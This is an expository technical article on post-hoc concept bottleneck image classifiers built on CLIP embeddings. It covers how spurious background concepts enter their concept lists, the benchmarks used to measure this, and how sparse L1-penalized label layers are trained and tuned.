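# Post-hoc concept bottleneck models built on vision-language embeddings: spurious concepts and sparse label layers

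## Concept bottlenecks, image-text embeddings and spurious cues

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that uses a pretrained image encoder, left unchanged, to score each image against a list of short text descriptions, called concepts, such as "webbed feet", "hooked beak" or "beach". A linear layer, called the label layer, then predicts the class from those scores. Because the label layer has one weight for each pair of concept and class, a person can look up which concepts push an image toward which class. They may find that the model identifies a gull largely by the concept "beach". Researchers often make the label layer sparse, so that only a few concepts count toward each class and a person can check them all. The evidence on whether sparsity also removes spurious concepts like "beach" varies in kind and quality.

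### Concepts first, class second

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its name and its modern form. In this model, a function g turns an image x into a vector of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a second function f turns those values into a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). The concept vector is called a "bottleneck" because f receives information about the image only through ĉ.

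"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests the method on two tasks. The first is grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays from ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second is identifying the species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, from 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color and beak shape. The label predictor f can be trained on the true concept labels (independent training) or on the outputs of an already trained concept predictor g (sequential), or f and g can be trained together on a weighted sum of the class error and the concept errors (joint). On the birds, an ordinary network got 17.5% of test photographs wrong, the joint bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur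 can also correct that one value and see how the grade changes.

Training a concept bottleneck model requires someone to label every concept on every training image. CUB has 112 concept labels per photograph, and the crowdworkers' labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. Most image datasets have no concept labels.

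Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) set out to remove this limitation in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They keep an existing network frozen and learn each concept separately, from a different dataset if necessary, using 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. On CUB, an original-style bottleneck built on the same frozen network needed about twenty times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy. They also describe a version that needs only the concepts' names and no images labeled for concepts, but it requires an encoder that can compare images with text.

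### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

An encoder turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of some hundreds of numbers that one can treat as an arrow in a space of as many dimensions. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The arrows (1, 2) and (2, 1), for instance, have a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8. Length plays no part, so doubling every entry of u changes nothing.

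Two encoders must be trained together to produce comparable embeddings. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, the pair of encoders used in most post-hoc concept bottleneck models. Its training data were 400 million images collected from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, computes all N × N cosine similarities between the images and the texts, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N false ones lower. The loss measures how well the encoders pick the right text for each image and the right image for each text. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each image is compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones.

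To classify an image, one embeds the image and the class names, typically in a phrase like "a photo of a gull", and picks the class with the highest similarity. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark dataset with 1,000 classes, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labeled training examples. Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure is a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates. A post-hoc model computes similarities in the same way before it predicts a class, but it uses texts such as "webbed feet" and "hooked beak" instead of class names, and the similarities become concept scores.

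CLIP learns to match whole captions with whole images, and nothing in the loss ties a word to a region of the picture. If captions of gulls tend to mention the sea, then the sea in a photograph helps to identify the right caption, and the encoder can lower its loss by using it. A score for "webbed feet" may therefore depend partly on the water around the feet. Researchers have since measured how much CLIP's scores depend on backgrounds.

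### Spurious correlations and the worst group

Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs are on water. A water background then predicts the class almost as well as anything about the bird. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most of the training examples but is no part of what makes a bird a waterbird, and it fails for a duck on a lawn. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites chest x-ray classifiers that learned physical features of the scanner and then did badly at new hospitals. The paper argues that the damage depends on how often the cue and class occur together, how easy the cue is to learn, and how hard the class itself is to learn. A strong correlation does no harm if the model cannot detect the cue, but water is easy to detect.

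Average accuracy hides such failures because the images that break the pattern are rare. The standard solution is to group the test images by class and background and report the accuracy for each group. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Class | Background | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Landbird | Water | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Waterbird | Water | 80 | 76 | 95% |
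| Waterbird | Land | 10 | 4 | 40% |

This classifier gets 185 of 200 images right, an average accuracy of 92.5%. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, for waterbirds on land. If the test set had equal numbers from each group, the same classifier's average would drop to about 76%, so an average means little unless one knows the mix of groups. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the mix, but computing it requires a background label for every test image.

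### Waterbirds and MetaShift

The bird example is also a real dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene pictures. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, so 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

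The test set deliberately breaks the pattern by splitting each class evenly between the two backgrounds. *ExMap* (2024) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. With 642 images, a worst-group accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The validation images, which researchers use to tune their settings, have the same even split. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a real project would rarely have such a validation set, and that tuning for the worst group would be noisier without one.

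An ordinarily trained network in their experiments reached 97.3% accuracy on average, weighted by the training proportions, and 60.0% on the worst group. With a strong penalty on the squared weights of the whole network, average accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, because a network that can no longer fit every training image stops fitting the rare ones first. The same penalty did help when combined with group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group, and worst-group accuracy reached 84.6%. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. Penalizing squared weights throughout a network differs from using a sparse label layer, so this is not a direct test of sparsity, but it is a reason not to assume that a more constrained model relies less on the background.

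Waterbirds remains a standard test. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses it, including to test a vision-language model prompted to ignore the background. The dataset's artificiality is a known drawback. *SpurLens* (2025) notes that a model may fail because the images look pasted together rather than because of the spurious cue, and that the dataset was designed for models trained on its skewed images. None of the multimodal language models in that study had such training, yet all showed sizable performance gaps between backgrounds. A post-hoc concept bottleneck falls between these cases because its encoder has not been trained on the skewed images, but its label layer is trained only on them.

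*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) avoids the pasting by using ordinary photographs from Visual Genome, a large collection with tags for the objects in each image. It sorts the images of each class by what else is in the picture, such as cats with a sink, cats with a fence or dogs with a frisbee. This gives 12,868 sets across 410 classes, with about 200 images per set. A researcher can train on some sets and test on others, knowing exactly what differs between them. One of the paper's tests is to tell cats from dogs when most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.5% to 56.2% when the share of training images that went against this pattern dropped from 12% to 1%.

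Work on post-hoc models mostly uses MetaShift in a harsher way. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained five-class models on data in which every picture of a table also contained a dog, then tested them on tables without dogs. Other scenarios pair keyboards with cats, or cars with snow. Because the pairing has no exceptions in the training data, there is no minority group, and the main measure is accuracy on the class whose surroundings have changed. Each class has only 50 test images, so a single image changes that accuracy by two percentage points.

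Waterbirds is the more demanding of the two test beds. Bell and colleagues measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious cue. They train one network normally and another with extra weight on the rare groups, then take the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihoods that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst test group. A high value means that discouraging use of the cue helps a lot. Waterbirds scores 1.32. The cat-and-dog version of MetaShift scores 0.18, slightly below the 0.22 of a control dataset designed to have a practically useless cue. They also checked whether benchmarks of similar difficulty rank methods similarly. Waterbirds tied for the best result on this check, while MetaShift was near the bottom of the benchmarks that passed. These values are for one type of network and do not cover the table-with-dog scenarios, but they suggest that a gain on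 Waterbirds is stronger evidence of resistance to a misleading background than the same gain on cats and dogs. Results on Waterbirds do not always carry over to other benchmarks, however. In published results that Bell and colleagues reanalyzed, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

### TravelingBirds and the hope of robustness

When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, they used a dataset they called TravelingBirds to test whether a bottleneck might protect against misleading backgrounds. They cut the CUB birds out and pasted them onto Places scenes, as in Waterbirds, but kept all 200 species and gave each species its own randomly chosen kind of place. In training, every black-billed cuckoo might stand on a forest path. At test time they shuffled the assignment, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops instead. This is more adversarial than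 Waterbirds, where half of the test birds still have the background typical of their class in training.

| Model | Class error, ordinary CUB | Class error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottlenecks were somewhat worse than the standard network on ordinary photographs and about 14 points better under the background shift. The paper's explanation is that species share concepts. Many species have black wings, and each species had its own training background, so "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds and no single background predicted it. The data preparation strengthened this effect by dropping every attribute that fewer than ten species possess. The standard network predicts species directly from the image, and in the training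 data the background perfectly predicted the species.

The bottlenecks gave only partial protection. They still got nearly half the birds wrong, and their average concept error was about 7%, roughly double the 3% on ordinary CUB, so the backgrounds (or the pasting) had disturbed the concept values too. The authors call this a toy experiment and stress that the outcome depends on the choice of concepts and on the distribution shift. They would not expect an arbitrary concept set to make a model more robust.

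Later work on the same dataset is consistent with both the finding and the warning. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 58.4% accuracy for a newer concept model, against 51.8% for the joint bottleneck and 37.3% for the standard network. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), plain bottlenecks with the full concept set beat MixCEM, the more flexible model that the paper proposes, on the shifted backgrounds, but they lost this advantage in a version of TravelingBirds with some concepts missing.

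Much of this may not carry over to post-hoc models with text concepts. The bottlenecks in TravelingBirds learned each concept from human labels, and every concept described the bird. A list of text concepts may well include "beach" or "forest", and the score for "webbed feet" is not trained on labels that tie it to the feet. The sharing argument is also weaker on Waterbirds, which has two classes and two kinds of background. A concept that mostly waterbirds have will usually appear with water, because 95% of their training images have water backgrounds.

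## Building the classifier from text descriptions

To build a post-hoc model on CLIP, a researcher lists concepts, embeds each one as text, scores every training image against every concept, and fits the label layer to the scores. Information about an image's background can enter the model through a concept that names the background, such as "beach", or through the score of a concept that seems unrelated to it, such as "webbed feet".

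### Drawing up the concept list

Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their text concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts that links words by typed relations. For each class, they collected terms for what the thing has, what kind of thing it is, its parts, its properties and its material. For example, "cat" yields "whiskers" and "sharp claws", and "truck" yields "bumper". They pooled the terms from all classes, so the label layer can use any term for any class.

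ConceptNet works well for common single words but badly for specialist names. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced it with GPT-3, a large language model. When they rebuilt their classifier with ConceptNet terms, accuracy on the 200 bird species of CUB fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because the database contains nothing about names such as "Groove billed Ani". On four other datasets, the switch lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Their method, Label-free CBM, asks GPT-3 for each class's superclasses, the most important features for recognizing it, and the things most commonly seen around it.

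Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, ask only about looks. Their five standard prompts request a description of what the class looks like, its appearance, its color, its pattern and its shape. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases, so that a sentence about a brown hen with a white chest becomes "brown" and "white chest". After removing class names, the method, LaBo, selects 50 phrases per class by two criteria. Coverage rewards a selection that resembles the whole range of candidates. Discriminability rewards phrases that fit the images of few classes. To compute it, LaBo averages the similarity between phrase c and the training images of each class y, turns these averages into shares p(y|c) that sum to 1, and takes the negative entropy

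D(c) = Σ_y p(y|c) log p(y|c).

With two classes, a phrase that fits both equally scores −0.69, and a phrase with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores better, at −0.33.

More recent methods look for concepts inside the encoder and name them afterwards. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image embedding as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. For each direction, they take the 20 images that activate it most. A vision-language model describes those images, and a second language model uses the descriptions to propose ten phrases for what the images share. The advantage of their method, PCBM-ReD, is that it lists things the encoder distinguishes in this dataset, whereas GPT-3 may propose the taste of a food or the habits of a bird. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, also start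 from a sparse autoencoder but select the few dozen directions a task needs and name only those.

### Scoring an image against a text

Let f(x) be the embedding of image x and c_i the text embedding of concept i. PCBM computes the concept score as

z_i = (f(x) · c_i) / ‖c_i‖².

The concept score is the signed length of the image embedding's projection onto the text embedding, divided by the text embedding's length. It is 1 if the projection equals the text embedding and 0 if the two embeddings are at right angles. The score equals the cosine similarity multiplied by ‖f(x)‖/‖c_i‖, so the two agree when both embeddings have length 1. LaBo uses the dot product f(x) · c_i without dividing by ‖c_i‖². Because this divisor is the same for every image, the label layer can compensate with a larger or smaller weight, so the choice matters mainly when training penalizes large weights.

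Nothing in this step involves training, and nothing checks whether the concept is present.

The label layer then gives each class k a total

s_k = b_k + Σ_i w_{k,i} z_i,

where w_{k,i} is the weight of concept i for class k and b_k is a constant. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Yuksekgonul and colleagues choose the weights that minimize the classification error on the training images plus an elastic-net penalty, which sets many weights to zero.

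### One image, three concepts, two classes

Suppose embeddings had only three entries, and a photograph of a gull on a beach had the embedding (1, 0.5, 2). The text embeddings and weights below are also invented. If the text embedding for "webbed feet" is (2, 0, 1), its dot product with the image embedding is 1×2 + 0.5×0 + 2×1 = 4. Dividing by the squared length of the text embedding, which is 5, gives a score of 0.8.

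| Concept | Text embedding | Score | Waterbird weight | Waterbird contribution | Landbird weight | Landbird contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | (2, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Hooked beak | (0, 2, 0) | 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Beach | (0, 0, 2) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Constant | | | | 0 | | 1.0 |
| Total | | | | 3.1 | | −1.1 |

The softmax gives the waterbird class a probability of 98.5%. The prediction is correct, and the table shows that it came mostly from "beach".

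If the same gull is on a lawn, and this changes only the third entry of the embedding, from 2 to 0, the score for "beach" drops to 0. The score for "webbed feet" drops from 0.8 to 0.4, although the feet are the same, because the text embedding of "webbed feet" also has a nonzero third entry. The totals become 0.5 for waterbird and 0.8 for landbird, so the model classifies the gull as a landbird. The waterbird total fell by 2.6 points, 2.0 through "beach" and 0.6 through "webbed feet". Someone reading the weights would notice only the loss through "beach".

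Real CLIP scores lie in a narrower range. Oikarinen and colleagues count a concept as present in a dataset if its five best-matching images score about 0.25 to 0.28 on average. They also rescale each concept's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. A below-average score can then count as evidence too, and their charts show it as "NOT" followed by the concept.

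### Other routes to a concept score

An ordinary network trained on ImageNet has no matching text encoder, so Label-free CBM trains a substitute for direct scoring. It computes CLIP's score for every training image and every concept, and then learns a linear projection W of the other network's embedding, with one output per concept, that imitates those scores. For concept i, let P_i be the list of CLIP's scores over all training images and q_i the list of the projection's outputs, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximizes

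sim(q_i, P_i) = (q_i³ · P_i³) / (‖q_i³‖ ‖P_i³‖),

where the cube applies to each entry. Cubing makes the most strongly matching images dominate: an image three standard deviations above the mean gets 27 times the value of an image one above. Once training is over, the method drops every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe this cutoff as a way to keep the concepts truthful, but it compares the projection with CLIP, not with what the images show. If CLIP gives pictures of water high scores for "webbed feet", a projection that responds to water passes. They also showed crowdworkers the ten images that most activated each of the 4,505 concepts in the ImageNet model, and 76.4% of the ratings agreed that the concept's name fitted. For neurons of the original network, with automatically generated names, the figure was 65.2%. The higher rate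 suggests that the names are mostly sensible, but raters who see ten pictures of webbed feet in water can't tell whether the score follows the feet or the water.

In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues translate another encoder's whole embedding into CLIP's instead of learning one output per concept. They train a single linear layer on ImageNet images to predict CLIP's embedding of an image from the other encoder's embedding of it. They can then score the translated embeddings against any text without further training. They tested this on RIVAL10, a dataset with labels for 28 attributes. A label layer on the 28 text scores classified 93.8% of images correctly, against 94.5% for a linear classifier given the true attribute labels. The scores were much less accurate as detectors of the attributes themselves, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.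 They still predicted the class almost as well as the true labels did, which suggests that they contained information about the class beyond the attributes they are named after.

PCBM-ReD writes the image embedding as a weighted sum of text embeddings, f(x) ≈ w₁c₁ + … + w_m c_m, and uses the coefficients as concept scores instead of separate similarities. Two overlapping texts such as "yellow petals" and "yellow flower" would both have high similarities with a sunflower, but in the sum their shared contribution is divided between them. The method discards whatever the sum fails to reproduce and trains a linear classifier on the rebuilt embedding. The label layer remains dense. Sparsity applies to each image's coefficients, but they are hardly sparse in practice. Gong and colleagues search for the best number of non-zero coefficients from 650 upwards, and the embeddings of their default encoder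 have 768 entries. That many independent text embeddings can reproduce nearly any image embedding, including whatever it contains about the background.

### Accuracy and the residual path

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested text concepts on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The third dataset, COCO-Stuff, is a collection of everyday scenes, from which they used 20 kinds of object that mostly appear in a typical context, such as wine glasses on dining tables. The original model is a linear classifier on the full CLIP embedding. The figures are accuracies for the two CIFAR datasets and mean average precision for COCO-Stuff.

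| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of text concepts | 206 | 527 | 822 |
| Original model | 0.888 | 0.701 | 0.770 |
| PCBM, 170 concepts learned from labeled images | 0.777 | 0.520 | 0.741 |
| PCBM, text concepts | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| PCBM-h, text concepts | 0.874 | 0.691 | 0.769 |

Text concepts did better than concepts learned from labeled images on all three datasets. Part of the gain may come from their number, since the CIFAR-100 model had three times as many text concepts as labeled ones. The text-concept models still fell 5.5 points short of the original model on CIFAR-10 and 10 points short on CIFAR-100. Text concepts are also less suited to specialist fields. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP unreliable on terms such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma, and used labeled images for skin lesions.

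PCBM-h closes most of the remaining gap by adding a residual path, a second linear layer r that takes the image embedding directly as input. The model adds r(f(x)) to the label layer's totals to make its final prediction. Once the concepts and the label layer are fixed, r is trained to correct the remaining errors. On CIFAR-100, this recovers nine tenths of the lost accuracy.

The residual path can do this because it receives the whole embedding, whereas a label layer can only use differences between images that change at least one concept score. If the concept list in the gull example had no "beach", the residual layer could still put a weight on the third entry of the embedding, the one that changed when the gull moved to the lawn. The model would then depend on the beach without having a concept for it, and its table of concept weights would not show this. Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept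 that PCBM-h is less interpretable, and they found that deleting a spurious concept improved PCBM-h less than it improved PCBM. Yang and colleagues object more strongly that the residual path in effect averages the bottleneck with an ordinary black-box classifier.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the predictions of PCBM and PCBM-h on the two CIFAR datasets, using the 170 labeled concepts. The two models mostly agreed when PCBM was confident, and when PCBM-h changed a prediction, the change usually corrected a mistake. This is some reassurance that the residual does not routinely override the concepts. But the CIFAR test images come from the same source as the training images, so a correction based on a typical background would also count as a corrected mistake.

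Later methods come close to the original model's accuracy without a residual path. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the same CLIP encoder, Label-free CBM reaches 86.4% and 65.1%, LaBo 87.9% and 69.1%, and PCBM-ReD 88.6% and 70.0%. (These papers report 84.5% and 56.0% for PCBM, which differs from the table above. Yang and colleagues cite a workshop version, so the figures may come from an earlier draft.) Label-free CBM was the first concept bottleneck model at the scale of ImageNet, where it reached 71.95%, against 76.13% for the standard network. None of these comparisons shows that the scores follow their concepts, because the test images have the same typical surroundings as the training images, and a model that picks up the surroundings through its concept scores gains accuracy.

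### How backgrounds get onto the list

Spurious concepts enter most directly through the prompt that asks for things commonly seen around a class. For CIFAR-10, whose classes include ships and automobiles, GPT-3's answers to the three prompts included "the sea", "the ocean", "a road", "a street" and "a gas station". These answers are correct, and they help the classifier on ordinary photographs, which is presumably why the prompt is included. For CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt for important features.

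Asking only about the object reduces the problem of spurious concepts but doesn't eliminate it. None of the five ConceptNet relations that PCBM uses covers where a thing is found. Yet in its COCO-Stuff models, the five concepts with the highest weights include "traffic circle" and "intersection" for cars, "kitchen" for microwaves, and "bathroom" and "toilet" for hair driers. Pooling concepts across classes makes this easier, because a term that properly describes one class can then serve as a cue for any other. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider it a benefit that the method exposes these cues, since an ordinary classifier would use them without showing them.

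LaBo prompts GPT-3 for descriptions of appearance, but on a dataset of human actions it uses different prompts, including one for what is visible when a person performs the action. The three highest-weighted concepts for surfing then include "deep blue color" and a phrase about sending a spray of water into the air. The selection step can also favor concepts that describe the setting, because discriminability depends on the training images. On Waterbirds, a phrase about the ocean would fit nearly all waterbirds and few landbirds, so it would rank high if GPT-3 had proposed it.

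Selecting concepts for discriminability also seems to make them describe their top-scoring images less well. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images with the highest CLIP score for each of LaBo's highly weighted concepts and asked which of them the concept described. On average across 11 datasets, the annotators chose 14.1% of the images, compared with 22.5% when the concepts were picked at random. Some of the datasets have very small, blurry images, which lowers both figures. The difference suggests that CLIP often scores the phrases that best separate the classes on something other than their meaning.

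Language-model lists also vary from run to run. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet list, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy was almost exactly the same, but the concepts behind individual predictions could be quite different. A spurious concept that is missing from one list may turn up in the next.

### Filters and what they let through

Label-free CBM has five filters, and Oikarinen and colleagues list what each removed from the CIFAR-10 list, which shrank from 177 concepts to 142.

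| Filter | Removed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Too similar to a class name | 10 | "a cat", "a plane", "truck driver" |
| Too similar to another concept | 10 | "a street", "the ocean", "4 wheels" |
| Low CLIP scores on the training images | 7 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" |
| Projection fails to imitate CLIP | 5 | "a wheel", "a house", "a coffee mug" |

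The filters removed "a street" and "the ocean" only because they duplicated "a road" and "the sea", which stayed. Yet they also removed "legs" and "a wheel", which are parts of animals and vehicles in the dataset. The authors designed the filters to make explanations readable and shorten the list, and never claimed that the filters remove spurious concepts. The last two filters may favor backgrounds, because they keep whatever CLIP detects strongly in the training images, and a large area of sea is easy to detect.

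To address this problem, PCBM-ReD has a language model rate each candidate phrase from 1 to 10 and keeps only those that score above 6. The instructions ask for visible phrases that describe the object in detail and tell the classes apart, and they warn against shortcuts such as unrelated background. Because each phrase gets a single overall rating, a background phrase that separates the classes well loses points for being a shortcut but gains them for telling the classes apart. The language model is also given only the phrases and a description of the task, so it has to infer from general knowledge which backgrounds are misleading in this dataset. In a survey of 39 volunteers, explanations from the full method got higher ratings than those from a version without this step, including on whether the concepts had a causal relationship to the class. The survey used only images that the model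 had classified correctly, and none came from a dataset with a deliberately misleading background.

Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, point out that GPT-3's lists may contain concepts tied to spurious correlations. To remove these, they drop concepts that resemble words correlated with the class in machine-written descriptions of the training images.

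A person can also read the list, which is easy with a few dozen concepts but impractical with 4,505. Stammer and colleagues give this as one argument for small bottlenecks. They also warn that a well-named concept can still track a spurious correlation, and recommend comparing the names with knowledge of the subject. In the gull example, a careful reader would remove "beach" from the list. With the other weights unchanged, the model would still classify the gull on the beach as a waterbird, by 1.1 to 0.4, and the same gull on the lawn as a landbird, by 0.8 to 0.5. The lawn image would still be misclassified because the score for "webbed feet" falls by half when the beach is absent.

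## The sparse label layer and what its penalty selects

The ImageNet model in Label-free CBM has 4,505 concepts and 1,000 classes, so its label layer has about 4.5 million weights, far more than anyone can read. Researchers therefore train the layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights belong to concepts that predict the class well in the training images, and "beach" may predict it better than "webbed feet".

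### The training objective

For PCBM, Yuksekgonul and colleagues choose the weights that minimize

(1/n) Σ −log p(y | x) + (λ / NK) Ω(w), where Ω(w) = α Σ |w_{k,i}| + (1 − α) Σ w_{k,i}².

The first term is the cross-entropy. For each of the n training images x, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. In the earlier example, the gull had a waterbird probability of 98.5% on the beach, for a loss of 0.015, and 43% on the lawn, for a loss of 0.85. The second term is the elastic net, a mix of the L1 penalty (the sum of absolute weights) and the sum of squared weights. λ sets its strength and α sets the mix. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use α = 0.99 throughout, so the penalty is almost pure L1. The six weights in the gull example have absolute values that sum to 7.2 and squares that sum to 10.3, which gives Ω = 7.23.

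Dividing the total penalty by the number of concepts N and the number of classes K averages it over the weights, so the same λ penalizes each weight less in a larger model. On CIFAR-100, with λ = 2 and 527 text concepts, the penalty on a weight of 1 is about 0.00004. The reported strength for the COCO-Stuff models is 0.001. On CUB, with λ = 0.01, 112 concepts and 200 classes, the penalty on a weight of 1 is less than a millionth, which is probably too small to remove many weights. Two models trained with an elastic-net penalty may therefore differ greatly in sparsity.

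### Why L1 gives exact zeros

The effect is easiest to see with one concept and squared loss in place of cross-entropy. Let the concept score z and the label y both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The quantity to minimize is

½ E(y − wz)² + λ|w| = ½ (1 − 2ρw + w²) + λ|w|.

Suppose ρ is positive. Raising w slightly above zero lowers the error at a rate of ρ and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. If ρ is smaller than λ, the increase never pays and the best weight is exactly zero. Otherwise the best weight is ρ − λ. Negative correlations work the same way, so the general solution is

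w = sign(ρ) · max(|ρ| − λ, 0).

This operation is called soft thresholding. A penalty of ½λw² instead gives w = ρ/(1 + λ), which shrinks the weight but never removes it, because the penalty on a tiny weight is close to zero. With ρ = 0.2 and λ = 0.25, L1 gives 0 and the squared penalty gives 0.16.

The two penalties also treat overlapping concepts differently. If "beach" and "the sea" had identical scores, the L1 penalty would be the same for one weight of 1 as for two weights of 0.5, so it would not favor keeping both. The squared penalty would be 1 for the single weight and 0.5 for the pair, so it would favor splitting the weight between them. With α = 0.99, this grouping effect is weak, and a sparse layer may well list "beach" and omit "the sea" even though either would have worked. If someone deletes "beach" and retrains, "the sea" will probably take its place.

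### The regularization path

With thousands of concepts and cross-entropy loss, no simple formula gives the weights, and the right λ is unknown in advance. The usual solution is to compute a regularization path, a series of models fitted with penalties ranging from very strong to very weak. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) introduced GLM-SAGA, a solver that does this for large image datasets. The paper used it to train replacements for the last layer of ordinary networks, where the inputs are unnamed features. Label-free CBM and many later concept models use GLM-SAGA for their label layers.

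GLM-SAGA first rescales every input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without rescaling, a concept whose scores vary little would need a larger weight, and so incur a larger penalty, to have the same influence as other concepts. The solver then finds the smallest λ at which all weights are zero. For squared loss, this is the largest absolute correlation between any input and the label, divided by α. It then lowers λ in 100 steps of about 7% each, down to a thousandth of the starting value. The solver starts each step from the previous solution, which saves most of the computation because neighboring solutions are similar.

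At each λ, the solver goes through the images in small batches. For each batch, it computes how the error changes with each weight, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and applies soft thresholding. Estimates from small batches are noisy, so the solver also stores each training image's most recent contribution and uses the average to correct each step. For a linear layer, this takes only one stored number per image and class. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with 2,048 inputs, GLM-SAGA computed the path in 33 minutes on a graphics card, while the standard package glmnet took nearly 13 hours on a processor. A full ImageNet path took about six hours.

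Concepts enter the path one after another as λ falls, starting with the one most correlated with the label. Wong and colleagues suggest reading this order as a ranking of how much each input helps accuracy.

### Choosing the strength

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tune λ on a held-out part of the training set. Wong and colleagues take the sparsest model on the path whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, this left each class with about 20 to 30 of the 2,048 inputs.

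Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, set the sparsity directly. They define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as

NEC = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_i 1{w_{k,i} ≠ 0},

the average number of non-zero weights per class. To reach a target such as 5, they follow the GLM-SAGA path from the sparse end until the count is close, and then remove the smallest weights until it is exact. Because NEC is an average, some classes may use more than five concepts and others fewer. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) still follows much the same recipe, with rescaled concept scores, α = 0.99 and λ tuned to a target sparsity.

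A short list of the largest weights describes a label layer accurately only if the layer uses few concepts, so showing people the five largest weights of a dense layer may not explain its predictions. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class in models trained on CUB. This changed 49% of the predictions of Label-free CBM and 81% of those of LaBo, but only 0.12% of those of VLG-CBM, which they had trained to an NEC of 5. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues found that removing all but the ten largest weights per class reduced a dense layer's accuracy from 74.0% to 58.5%, and a sparse layer's only from 72.2% to 69.8%.

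None of these rules can distinguish a spurious concept from a genuine one. They measure accuracy or count weights, and a background that predicts the class in the training images normally predicts it in the validation images too.

### Fixed budgets per class

Some methods replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of features. *QPM* (2025) selects features and assigns them to classes by solving a single optimization problem in which every weight is either 0 or 1. The objective rewards features that match their assigned classes and penalizes selecting similar features. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the method to a frozen image encoder and requires the same number of features for every class. *MonoQPM* (2026), which builds on the same model, describes a typical maximum of five features per class. These methods use features learned from images, without text descriptions, and then adapt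 them to their assignments.

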